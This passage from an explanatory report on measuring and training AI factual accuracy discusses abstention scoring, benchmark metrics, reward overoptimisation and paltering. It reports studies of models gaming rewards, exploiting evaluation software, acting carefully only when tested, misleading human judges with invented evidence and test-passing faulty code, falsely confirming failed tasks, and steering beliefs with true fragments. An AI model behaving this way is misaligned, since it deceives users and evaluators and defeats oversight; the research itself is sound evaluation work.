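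The apparent rise in accuracy on answered questions deserves little weight either. It rests on about 35 answers, with a 95 per cent interval from 49 to 79 per cent. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the same measure fell from 54.2 per cent to 20 per cent, but the lower figure is based on only five answers, one of them right.

Whatever the cause, a cap on errors would be a poor way to judge the outcome. If a buyer of legal software allowed wrong answers on at most 5 per cent of questions, the original model would fail with 40 per cent wrong and the trained one would pass with 3.7 per cent, even though it left nearly nine in ten questions unanswered. The penalty rule does not fully solve this problem. With a penalty of 1, the original model scores 10 points per 100 questions and the trained one 3.5, but with a penalty of 3, the original scores −70 and the trained one about −4. The second ranking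 is defensible, because a model barely better than a coin toss should not be answering legal questions. Still, neither model should pass, and the buyer can see that only from the absolute scores.

Sahoo and Shenk suggest rewarding correct answers or penalizing missing ones. They estimate that a bare correct answer would need a bonus of roughly 2 points on their reward scale to compete with a long essay that never commits to an answer, so adding a small accuracy term to a reward that mostly measures style would not have been enough. They also recommend putting the answer first, which has no drawback.

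### How AA-Omniscience counts abstentions

The best-known test that penalises wrong answers is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 short, difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software and other fields. Models answer without searching the web, and are told that they should answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

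A grading model sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a). The test then reports three figures:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score, which Artificial Analysis first called the Omniscience Index, subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so it is the same as Kalai and colleagues' rule at t = 0.5. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model failed to get right, including those it answered partially or not at all. It is easily mistaken for the share of answers that are false.

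Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a 3,000-question version of the test, in October 2026. It dropped questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had already published, so scores are not comparable with those from the first version. A different model leads on each measure. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score at 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy at 68 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent.

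The formulas imply that, out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets roughly 68 right and 22 wrong, while Carbon gets about 59 right and fewer than 5 wrong. Argon must get fewer than half right, since otherwise its net score would have placed it in the top three. Someone who can easily check each answer might reasonably choose Fable 5.1, but someone who cannot would be better off with Carbon. With a penalty of 3 instead of 1 for each wrong answer, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. That comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.1, which might have answered fewer questions if told to expect the heavier penalty.

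An accurate model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns a new fact. If Fable 5.1 learned the answer to one question on which it now abstains, it would have 69 right answers and the same 22 wrong ones, but its hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31, or from about 69 to 71 per cent. A release threshold based on this rate could therefore penalise a developer for teaching a model more facts.

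The same pattern appears across model generations. When the test was new, in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score of 4.8, getting 36 per cent of questions right and so about 31 per cent wrong. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed Fable 5.1 on the same version with an accuracy of 67 per cent and a score of 43, which implies about 24 per cent wrong. The newer model gave fewer wrong answers, but its hallucination rate was about 73 per cent, against about 49 per cent for the older one. Most of its gain came from greater knowledge, and little if any from better judgement about when to abstain.

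Artificial Analysis also combines its tests into an Intelligence Index, which developers often quote when they launch a model. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index doesn't use the net score, but gives accuracy a weight of 10 per cent and the complement of the hallucination rate a weight of 5 per cent. This partly meets Kalai and colleagues' request, since a mainstream index now gives some credit for abstaining, but it sets no fixed confidence threshold. For a model that has abstained on everything so far, answering raises the expected score once confidence exceeds one third, and this threshold moves as the model's record changes. A developer would therefore struggle to tell a model how confident it should be before answering.

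### Whether models respond to the penalty

A scoring rule that rewards the best behaviour may not produce it. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models adjust their answers to a stated threshold. The early AA-Omniscience results suggest that general instructions had a limited effect. Jackson and colleagues told all 36 models that abstaining was better than a wrong answer, yet only one model attempted fewer than 65 per cent of the questions, and none got more than 39 per cent right. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting gave a wrong answer to 81 per cent of the questions it did not get right.

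Thirty-three of the 36 models scored below zero. A model that knew its chances of being right, and abstained unless it was more likely right than wrong, would score below zero only by bad luck. The negative scores therefore show that these models misjudged their knowledge or did not act on what they knew. However, the instructions included no penalty or percentage, so this did not directly test the proposed remedy.

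A penalty of 1 also leaves plenty of room for guessing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon afterwards with a score of 13, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed this mainly to its accuracy, which was 14 points above the previous best. Those figures imply that it answered about 40 per cent of all the questions wrongly. With a penalty of 3, it would have fallen behind Claude 4.1 Opus.

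A more direct approach is to penalize hallucinations during training. *TruthRL* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method that gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a hallucination, the same values as AA-Omniscience. Models trained this way hallucinated less on knowledge tests than models trained with a right-or-wrong reward. This supports the view that scoring shapes behaviour, at least when the score is also the training reward and the test questions resemble the training ones.

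In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q along with its answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that score. A model with probability p of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, which gives an expected reward of p².

Both parts of this reward are necessary. If the model earned points only for accurate confidence, it could get a perfect score by giving a false answer and stating a confidence of zero. The point for correctness prevents this, because p² is largest for the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues found that their reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. A release test that used this reward would not need a single threshold chosen in advance, because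 each user could decide how much confidence is enough, but users would have to read and understand the numbers.

### What silence costs users

A small model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer most questions. MiniCPM5-1B, with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had the lowest hallucination rate of any model on the first version of AA-Omniscience in September 2026, at 1 per cent. Its net score was −1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) reported as the best in its size class and credited to an "honest posture" of declining most questions. Together, the two figures imply that it answered at most about one question in a hundred correctly, which makes it almost useless as a source of facts.

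Declining often also doesn't mean that a model declines the right questions. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the larger MiniCPM5-2B attempted only 29 per cent of the questions and got 8 per cent of the whole set right, so it was right on little more than a quarter of those it attempted. Declining so often lowered its hallucination rate to 22 per cent but did not make its answers reliable.

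Under the net score, abstaining from every question becomes less competitive as models improve. A model that did so would have ranked fourth of the 36 that Jackson and colleagues tested, but on the current version it would be 54 points behind the leader. The developer of a strong model therefore has little to gain from abstaining under the net score, but abstaining remains the safest strategy under a cap on errors, however good the model is.

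Scoring abstention at zero assumes that silence doesn't harm the user, which is often roughly true. If Air Canada's chatbot had declined to answer Jake Moffatt's question about bereavement fares, he could have looked up the rule on another page of the site. But someone who has nobody else to ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix may be worse off with no answer than with one that is probably right.

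An evaluator can account for the harm of silence by penalizing abstention. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and an abstention loses half a point, answering has the higher expected score when p − 3(1 − p) > −0.5, where p is the probability of being correct. This lowers the threshold for answering from 0.75 to 0.625. But the evaluator has to quantify the harm of silence as well as the harm of error, and both depend on who is asking and what they will do with the answer. Kalai and colleagues regard a penalty that matched real harms as impractical for this reason, and prefer an openly stated threshold even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

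### Disputes over the diagnosis

Some researchers think hallucination has deeper causes than scoring. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue that it is mathematically inevitable, whereas Kalai and colleagues hold that it is inevitable only for pretrained models that have had no further training. One of Mohsin and colleagues' proofs pairs each possible model with a different question and defines the correct answer as something other than that model's output, so every model gets at least one question wrong. Another proof uses the halting problem, the fact that no algorithm can correctly determine for every computer program whether it will ever finish running.

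These proofs do not refute Kalai and colleagues, because neither allows for abstention. In the halting proof a model must output yes or no, and in the other proof "I don't know" would count as a mismatch. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise answers "I don't know". This system would never hallucinate, but it would be a very limited product. The practical lesson from both papers is that a general-purpose system cannot answer everything and always be right. Mohsin and colleagues agree that right-or-wrong grading is one cause of fabrication.

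A more serious limitation is that real answers rarely fit into three categories. The penalty rule gives a trivial slip and a dangerous falsehood the same penalty. It also offers no obvious way to score a hedged answer, an answer that leaves out a doubtful detail, or a request for clarification. "Sometime in autumn" would be a true and useful answer to the question about Kalai's birthday, but a test that requires a day and a month would give it no credit. Kalai and colleagues accept this criticism but defend three categories as better than two.

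Researchers also disagree about which tests should penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues would add confidence thresholds to SWE-bench, a test in which models repair faults in software. Artificial Analysis (2025) distinguishes factual questions, where a model should never make things up, from work such as coding, where an attempt that might fail is still useful. The difference is how easily someone can catch a mistake. A programmer who runs automatic checks on every proposed repair loses only a few minutes on a bad one and would want the model to try even at low confidence, but one who installs repairs unchecked needs a much higher threshold. A release rule with one threshold for every use would make the model withhold repairs that the first programmer wants or offer repairs that are too risky for the second.

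## Training models to score well on factual accuracy

The scores discussed so far mostly describe finished systems. Developers can also use a score as a reward during training, and the score's flaws then have much more influence on what the system says.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, a checker scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, with an average of 0.6. In one common method, the software reinforces the 0.9 answer with a weight of +0.3 and discourages the 0.3 answer with a weight of −0.3. This calculation uses only the scores, not why the checker gave them, so if the checker gave 0.9 to a false answer because it sounded authoritative, the model becomes more likely to sound authoritative.

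Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, notes that the reward models used in training do much the same job as the metrics used in evaluation, since both take a text and return a score. But a metric's mistakes do more harm in training. If a metric wrongly approves one answer in a hundred, a report based on it is off by about a percentage point. If developers train a model on the same metric for long enough, the model may come to give that kind of answer most of the time.

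### The four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can stop tracking its goal when people optimise for the measure.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If a developer builds 20 versions of a model and picks the one with the highest accuracy score, part of that version's lead is luck. If luck accounts for half the variation in scores, a version that scores 4 points above average is typically only 2 points above average in true accuracy. It is still the best choice, so regressional Goodhart makes progress look larger than it is but does not reverse it.

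In extremal Goodhart, optimisation produces cases unlike those in which the measure correlated with the intended goal. Among answers that people write, those with more references may well be more accurate. A model trained to maximise references will include far more of them than any person would, and we cannot infer the accuracy of its answers from the correlation in human ones.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure is correlated with a goal, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. For example, negation is correlated with truth in TruthfulQA, so training a model to say "no" more often would raise its score without making it better informed.

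Adversarial Goodhart involves deliberate manipulation of the measure. A developer might train on leaked test questions, or a capable model might recognise when it is being tested and be careful only then. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) described the models in its experiments as too weak for such strategies, but warned that later ones might not be. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a report of leading models exploiting the evaluation software or visible test cases instead of completing the task.

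Ulurmak and Kurban also caution that a symptom alone is not enough to identify which form is present. Sahoo and Shenk's legal model, which piled up case citations instead of answering, could be an example of two of them. The failure would be extremal if citations help in moderation and training went too far, or causal if good legal answers contain citations but adding citations does not make an answer good. An experimenter could find out by rewarding only a modest increase in citations and checking whether the answers improved.

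### How quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* is the classic measurement of what happens as training continues. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the experiment used a fixed reward model, called the gold model, instead. The experimenters trained other reward models to imitate the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against one of these imitations and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

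They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the trained model's outputs and the original model's, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The gold score at first rose with the square root of this distance, so quadrupling the distance doubled the improvement. Beyond a certain distance, the gold score fell even as the imitation's score kept rising.

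*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why high scores become less reliable as training continues. Early in training, the model's answers resemble those the reward model was trained on, so a high score usually indicates quality. Later, training pushes the model towards kinds of answer that were rare in that data, and the reward model has little except surface features to score them by.

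How bad the decline gets depends on the size of the checker's largest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure M as the goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are extremely rare and optimising M does little damage. If very large errors are more common than very large values of G, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and among them a higher M goes with a lower G. A fact-checker that makes small random errors is therefore a safer training target than one that is usually right but gives the highest score to any falsehood written in a particular style, even if both are wrong equally often.

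More data allows more optimisation, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit on the improvement in a simplified mathematical model:

improvement ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data (not the measure M above), and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, no training method can get further improvement from the data. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 38 per cent.

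Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the pattern explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results. In both studies, however, "true" quality is another model's rating of an answer's general quality, so the experiments do not show how much training on factual accuracy is safe. They do show that a developer cannot tell from the training score alone when quality has started to fall, and so needs a separate measure.

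### Factual precision and how to inflate it

The most widely used score for long answers is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that a source supports. FActScore, a popular tool for measuring it, uses a language model to split a text into short claims, sentence by sentence, and then checks whether Wikipedia supports each one. A later tool, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and uses Google Search to look for evidence.

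If a system writes a biography containing ten claims and six are supported, its factual precision is 60 per cent. The table shows several ways to raise it.

| Change to the biography | Supported | Unsupported | Factual precision | Different, useful true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 60% | 6 |
| Correct two of the false claims | 8 | 2 | 80% | 8 |
| Keep only the two safest claims | 2 | 0 | 100% | 2 |
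| Add ten truisms, such as "she was a person" | 16 | 4 | 80% | 6 |
| Repeat one true claim in ten other wordings | 16 | 4 | 80% | 6 |
| Add 30 true claims about her profession in general | 36 | 4 | 90% | 6 |

Adding truisms to a biography raises its score as much as correcting two errors, even though every false claim remains. The highest-scoring biography omits most of the facts the system could have stated correctly.

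Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, tested how much padding can raise a FActScore. They trained one version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to write biographies made up of truisms, and another to repeat easy facts. The model's ordinary biographies scored 54.0 per cent, the truisms 83.0 and the repetitions 78.0. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2 per cent with truisms. In another test, they made about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies false and added padding. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

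Their remedy, Core, filters claims before they are checked. It starts from a list of truisms for the subject, such as "this person exists", and estimates how probable each claim is given those truisms. Each claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a claim that is 99 per cent probable gets about 0.01 and one that is 1 per cent probable gets about 4.6. Core then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight, subject to the rule that no claim in the set implies another. It drops claims that follow from the truisms. With Core, Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 49.6 per cent, its truisms 36.2 and its repetitions 21.9, while GPT-2's truisms fell below 1 per cent.

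The Core filter usually changes scores little when nobody is trying to cheat. *DnDScore* (2024) reports that removing duplicate claims with Core changed FActScore by no more than 2 per cent in most set-ups and by almost 4 per cent in one. But Core solves only part of the problem. In the example above, it should bring the versions with truisms and repetitions back to about 60 per cent. The two-claim version would still score 100 per cent, and the version padded with facts about the profession would stay near 90 per cent unless the evaluator also turned on a relevance check.

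### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Jiang and colleagues deliberately taught their models to pad, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that something similar can happen unintentionally. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high factual precision but barely addressed the question.

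They therefore designed a reward with three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

F is the number of supported claims and T is the number of all claims, so the first part is close to factual precision. The added 1 avoids division by zero. It also discourages very short answers, since a single supported claim earns 0.5 and ten earn 0.91. The second part rewards detail, with diminishing returns. In the third part, B is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one written by the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance.

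Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with different combinations of these parts. The figures below are averages over six benchmarks, so the precision column cannot be calculated exactly from the claim counts. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
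|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, detail weight 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, detail weight 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone cut unsupported claims by more than half. Padding could not have done this, so some of the improvement was real, but GPT-4o still preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Adding the reward for detail raised precision further, but GPT-4o liked the answers even less because the model had filled them with general statements that were true but irrelevant. Replacing the detail reward with the relevance reward lowered precision by about 6 points and produced answers that GPT-4o preferred to the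 original model's.

If a buyer had required factual precision of at least 70 per cent, only the version whose answers GPT-4o ranked lowest would have passed.

Another remedy is to reward recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes. If a good biography needed 12 facts, the two-claim version in the earlier example would have a recall of one sixth. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines recall with precision. But somebody has to decide which facts an answer should contain. Chen and colleagues rejected VeriScore's version of recall because it uses the same expected number of facts for every question in a benchmark.

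### Learning what the judge believes

Developers want models to have many qualities that can't be checked against an answer key, so they train on human judgement instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

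Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) explains why training a model to score well on factual accuracy may not teach it to be truthful. Suppose developers train a model on questions about superstitions and reward it for saying that nothing happens when you break a mirror or step on a crack. The model might learn to tell the truth, or it might learn to say "nothing happens" in answer to every question, including one about sticking a fork in an electrical socket. More varied examples rule out that mistake, but many rules other than telling the truth could still fit the examples.

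One such rule is to say whatever the person marking the answers believes. This rule earns the same reward as telling the truth if the marker never makes a mistake, and more if the marker does. If 30 of 1,000 answers are marked wrongly, a model that always told the truth would agree with 970 of the marks, while one that perfectly predicted the marker's beliefs would agree with all 1,000.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond that people monitor through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens. A second system, trained to answer questions about what the guard knows, could report that the diamond is gone, or it could predict what a person watching the camera would think and report that the diamond is safe. People who graded its answers during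 training by watching the camera would reward the second reply.

One possible solution is to have an expert who knows about the photograph mark the answers, so that the system would no longer score well by imitating an ordinary viewer. The centre objects that the system could then learn to imitate the expert, who also has limits. Developers could also favour simpler rules, on the theory that it is simpler for a system to report information it already has than to simulate a person's reasoning. This might fail if the system's internal concepts are very hard to translate into human ones. The centre considered about a dozen proposals and found none that worked in every case it could imagine, though a method that fails this demanding standard might still work for current systems.

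### Human approval without more correct answers

A milder version of the problem has already appeared in an experiment. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to choose between two answers to a question about a passage and to argue for its choice. They recruited 35 people to judge the answers. Each judge could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, but had only three minutes per question.

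Training with a reward model based on general human preferences raised the judges' approval by 9.4 percentage points, and training with one built for this task raised it by 6.0 points. In a separate test with computer programs, approval rose by 14.3 points. The share of correct answers barely increased in any of the three cases.

The judges also made more mistakes after the model was trained with the task-specific reward model. They accepted 65.1 per cent of wrong answers, up from 41.0 per cent, and their overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for random guessing. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtly flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues used a standard training method and did not train the model to mislead people.

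The programming experiment shows the mechanism most clearly. Judges in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by running two or three simple tests, so the experimenters rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed the judges' tests, and its programs became harder to read.

The models were small and are now several years old, and the judges worked under a time limit. The limit probably matters a lot, because the answer key for the reading questions also came from people, who had worked in groups of three to five without one. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against training on hasty judgements, but much weaker evidence against training on careful ones. However, careful judgements are too expensive to collect for every answer in a large training run.

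### AI judges

AI judges are cheaper, and developers increasingly use them to train models. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained this way inherits the judge's blind spots, because its target is one model's approximation of what people value.

One such blind spot is fluent failure, in which an agent politely confirms that it has completed a task when the action failed. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had a small language model judge transcripts of AI agents handling customer service requests, some of which contained this kind of failure. With general instructions, the judge passed 17.3 per cent of the failed attempts. With instructions refined on examples whose true outcome was known, it passed 11.5 per cent. Quinn and colleagues describe this as about half as many, but it is a third fewer,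 and the difference is three transcripts. The 17.3 per cent is the more useful figure, even though it comes from one small model, because nobody had trained the agents to please this judge. Training them to do so could raise the rate considerably.

Developers can have a second AI judge check the results for such errors, but Gehrmann found that judges tend to make the same mistakes. He asked several language models whether summaries were supported by their source articles, and their verdicts matched human labels 70 to 74 per cent of the time. If two judges with that accuracy made their mistakes independently, they would agree about 60 per cent of the time. The two reasoning models he tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed 89 per cent of the time. Some of the shared mistakes may be errors in the human labels, since human raters agreed with each other on only 73 per cent of cases. Even so,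 a second AI judge adds much less assurance than an independent check would. A smaller model trained for this task matched the human labels more closely than any of the general-purpose judges did.

Automated lie detectors raise the same concern, because a system trained against one may learn to avoid detection instead of learning not to lie.

### When training on an imperfect score works

Despite these problems, training on an imperfect score can make a model more accurate on questions it has not seen. Earlier work on rewarding abstention suggested this, and the final model from Chen and colleagues, trained on precision and relevance, is stronger evidence that it holds for long answers.

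They trained it on about 4,000 questions written by another language model and tested it on six benchmarks. Average factual precision rose by 23 points. The answers contained more supported claims and about half as many unsupported ones, so the gain did not come from padding or from saying less. Familiarity with the style of the questions does not explain it either, because the training questions were partly modelled on LongFact, which showed the smallest gain, at 19.4 points. The largest gain, 32.6 points, was on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions that people had checked.

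The main weakness is that the final test closely resembled the reward. Chen and colleagues trained with their own faster version of VeriScore and tested with the original, which used different language models. For the test, they also replaced the small Llama judge with GPT-4o. These changes guard against quirks of a particular model but not against mistakes common to the whole approach, such as accepting a false claim because several websites repeat it, and nobody checked the answers by hand.

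This training may have succeeded where Wen and colleagues observed failure because its checks were more thorough. VeriScore searched for evidence on every claim, whereas Wen's judges had three minutes to assess a long passage, so a persuasive falsehood was much more likely to get past them. A reward is safer when it is harder for the model to get a falsehood past the checker than to find a true statement.

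The reward also has to discourage easy tricks for raising the score. This is the only condition tested in a controlled comparison, where adding the relevance reward turned an unpopular model into a preferred one. But a reward can be designed to discourage only the tricks that someone has thought of. Even with the relevance reward, the off-topic padding came back when Chen and colleagues raised the weight on detail from 0.01 to 0.1.

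The amount of training probably matters too. Chen and colleagues trained the model on each question only once and penalised it for moving too far from its starting point, which should have kept it on the rising part of the curve. They did not test longer training.

To tell whether training has worked, developers need a test that differs from the reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* uses a cheap reward that doesn't look anything up during training, and a final evaluation that searches outside sources. If a regulator publishes the exact scoring method behind a release threshold, developers can train on that method, which makes it harder to keep the test separate from the reward. New questions would not help much if the same checker marked the answers. A certifier could instead have people check a random sample of answers. Chen and colleagues considered this too expensive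 for their study, citing an estimate of $4 per answer. At that price, checking 500 answers from before training and 500 from after would cost $4,000.

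## Misleading users with true statements

Even if a certifier could detect every false statement a system made, the system could still mislead people. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot selling an investment fund, which mentions the fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks. This is paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, and an answer that does this can have perfect factual precision.

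### Narrow and broad truthfulness

Evans and colleagues anticipated this problem when they proposed banning negligent falsehoods. They distinguish narrow truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, from broad truthfulness, which also means not misleading people with true ones, being clear and informative, and being open about the limits of one's knowledge. They want AI systems to be broadly truthful but would base the standard on narrow truthfulness, because a vague rule leaves developers unsure what it requires and makes violations hard to recognise. Under a narrow rule, evaluators can ignore why a system said something and how a particular listener took it. A narrow rule also almost never forces a system to disclose anything.

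They expect a narrow rule to prevent much of the harm that the least truthful systems would cause. They also expect AI systems to become better at misleading people without breaking any fixed rule, which is one reason they would tighten the standard over time.

### Displaced harm

Collman argues that a narrow rule may move deception elsewhere instead of reducing it, which he calls displaced harm. If developers train a system to make sales or earn high ratings, misleading users will sometimes improve its results. A ban on false statements leaves that incentive in place, so training will favour whatever still works, such as selective facts, suggestion, stories and emotional appeals. Even if the ban ruled out 95 per cent of the methods a system would otherwise have used to mislead users, the system might use the other 5 per cent much more often. Collman compares this to forbidding a strong chess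 program to deliver checkmate with its queen, since the program would still beat ordinary players just as often in other ways.

The remaining methods may also be harder to notice, because a customer can look up a false claim but has nothing to look up when a fact is left out. Customers who catch a chatbot lying also learn to be careful with it. If it makes only true statements, they get no such warning, and may trust it more because it passed a truthfulness test.

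Collman raises an objection to his own argument. If paltering works better than lying, a capable system will palter with or without a ban, so the ban would have no effect. The ban would make things worse only if the system would otherwise have lied. Collman suggests that lies might work faster but be easier to spot, so that without a ban users would suffer some harm and then adjust their trust. He presents this as a possibility to rule out, without claiming that it is likely. The displacement argument also applies only to systems with an incentive to mislead, since a system that misleads by accident has no reason to change its methods.

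### False conclusions from acceptable parts

A system can mislead someone by saying something true that, combined with the person's false belief, leads to a false conclusion. Suppose a customer believes that natural products are always safe, and a chatbot truthfully says that a supplement with dangerous side effects contains only natural ingredients. The customer concludes that the supplement is safe. The chatbot would have broken the truthfulness rule by saying this itself, but its statement about the ingredients was true.

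The same method works with uncertain claims. Suppose evaluators treat a plain assertion as negligent if it is less than 75 per cent likely to be true. A system could make four independent claims, each 80 per cent likely to be true, and all four would pass. The chance that all of them are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, so a user who accepts a conclusion that needs all four will probably be wrong.

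Collman thinks that questioning the system should expose a trick this obvious. He worries more about several systems that each contribute one part. If the user already believes one of four claims, and chatbots from three companies each state one of the other three, an adjudicator could not penalise any of the companies for its chatbot's statement. In return, the systems could later help spread one another's conclusions.

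*Lying with Truths* (2026) describes AI agents that cooperate in public to steer another model's beliefs, using only fragments that are individually true. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) distinguishes between whether each fragment is true, what the fragments jointly support, and whether the reader accepts the conclusion. A ban on false statements covers only the truth of each fragment. The readers in this research are AI models, so the findings do not show how easily the same method would mislead people.

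### Misleading ignorance and silence

Evans and colleagues would accept suitably hedged claims even on settled questions. For example, a system could suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They hold that expressing less confidence always makes a statement less likely to count as a negligent falsehood.

Collman replies that expressing doubt can also mislead. Suppose a system known to be well informed says it has no idea whether a claim is true, when most experts accept the claim. A user may infer that the question is harder than it looks, or that the experts are merely following one another. If the system has good evidence that the claim is true, its answer has made the user's beliefs less accurate.

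The effect can be large. Suppose a user thinks a drug is as likely to be safe as unsafe. The user expects the system to call it safe nine times in ten if it is safe, and one time in ten if it is not. If the system says only that it has no idea, a user who reasons correctly from these assumptions will lower the probability that the drug is safe from 50 per cent to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10 per cent.

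"I have no idea" is false if the system has good evidence, but evaluators often cannot check statements about a system's own beliefs. The system could also produce much the same effect without saying anything false, by discussing the drug and not mentioning its safety. To prohibit that, a standard would have to specify what information a system must volunteer, which the narrow rule was designed to avoid.

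### Heavier fines for obvious errors

Fines can also shift harm from one kind of error to another. Evans and colleagues suggest that sanctions should rise sharply with how obviously wrong a falsehood would seem to a well-informed person. Collman objects that obvious falsehoods often mislead fewer people. A chatbot that said the United States had three billion people would be further from the truth than one that said 370 million, but fewer users would believe it.

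He gives an example with two kinds of error, one obvious and one subtle, that do equal expected harm. The fine for the obvious error is four times the fine for the subtle one. If the developer halves the chance of one error, the chance of the other doubles.

Suppose the system initially makes 10 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones per 100,000 answers. An obvious error costs the developer $4,000 and a subtle one costs $1,000, but each error of either kind does one unit of harm.

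| Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total fines | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | $85,000 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | $50,000 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | $40,000 | 25 |
| 2.5 | 40 | $50,000 | 42.5 |

Harm is lowest with 10 errors of each kind, but fines are lowest with 5 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. A developer who minimises fines therefore pays 20 per cent less and causes 25 per cent more harm.

If there are x obvious errors, there are 100/x subtle ones, and the total fine in thousands of dollars is 4x + 100/x. This is lowest when 4 = 100/x², which gives x = 5. More generally, if the fine for an obvious error is r times the fine for a subtle one, minimising fines multiplies the harm by (√r + 1/√r)/2. With r = 9, harm rises by two thirds.

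Collman concedes that this exact situation is unlikely, and he offers no evidence that real systems face such a strict trade-off. If the developer could halve the obvious errors without adding subtle ones, harm would fall from 20 to 15 and the fines would have worked as intended. Equal fines would also solve the problem here, but only because the two kinds of error do equal harm. A regulator could not know that without measuring harm, which Evans and colleagues want to avoid.

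### Paltering after training for user satisfaction

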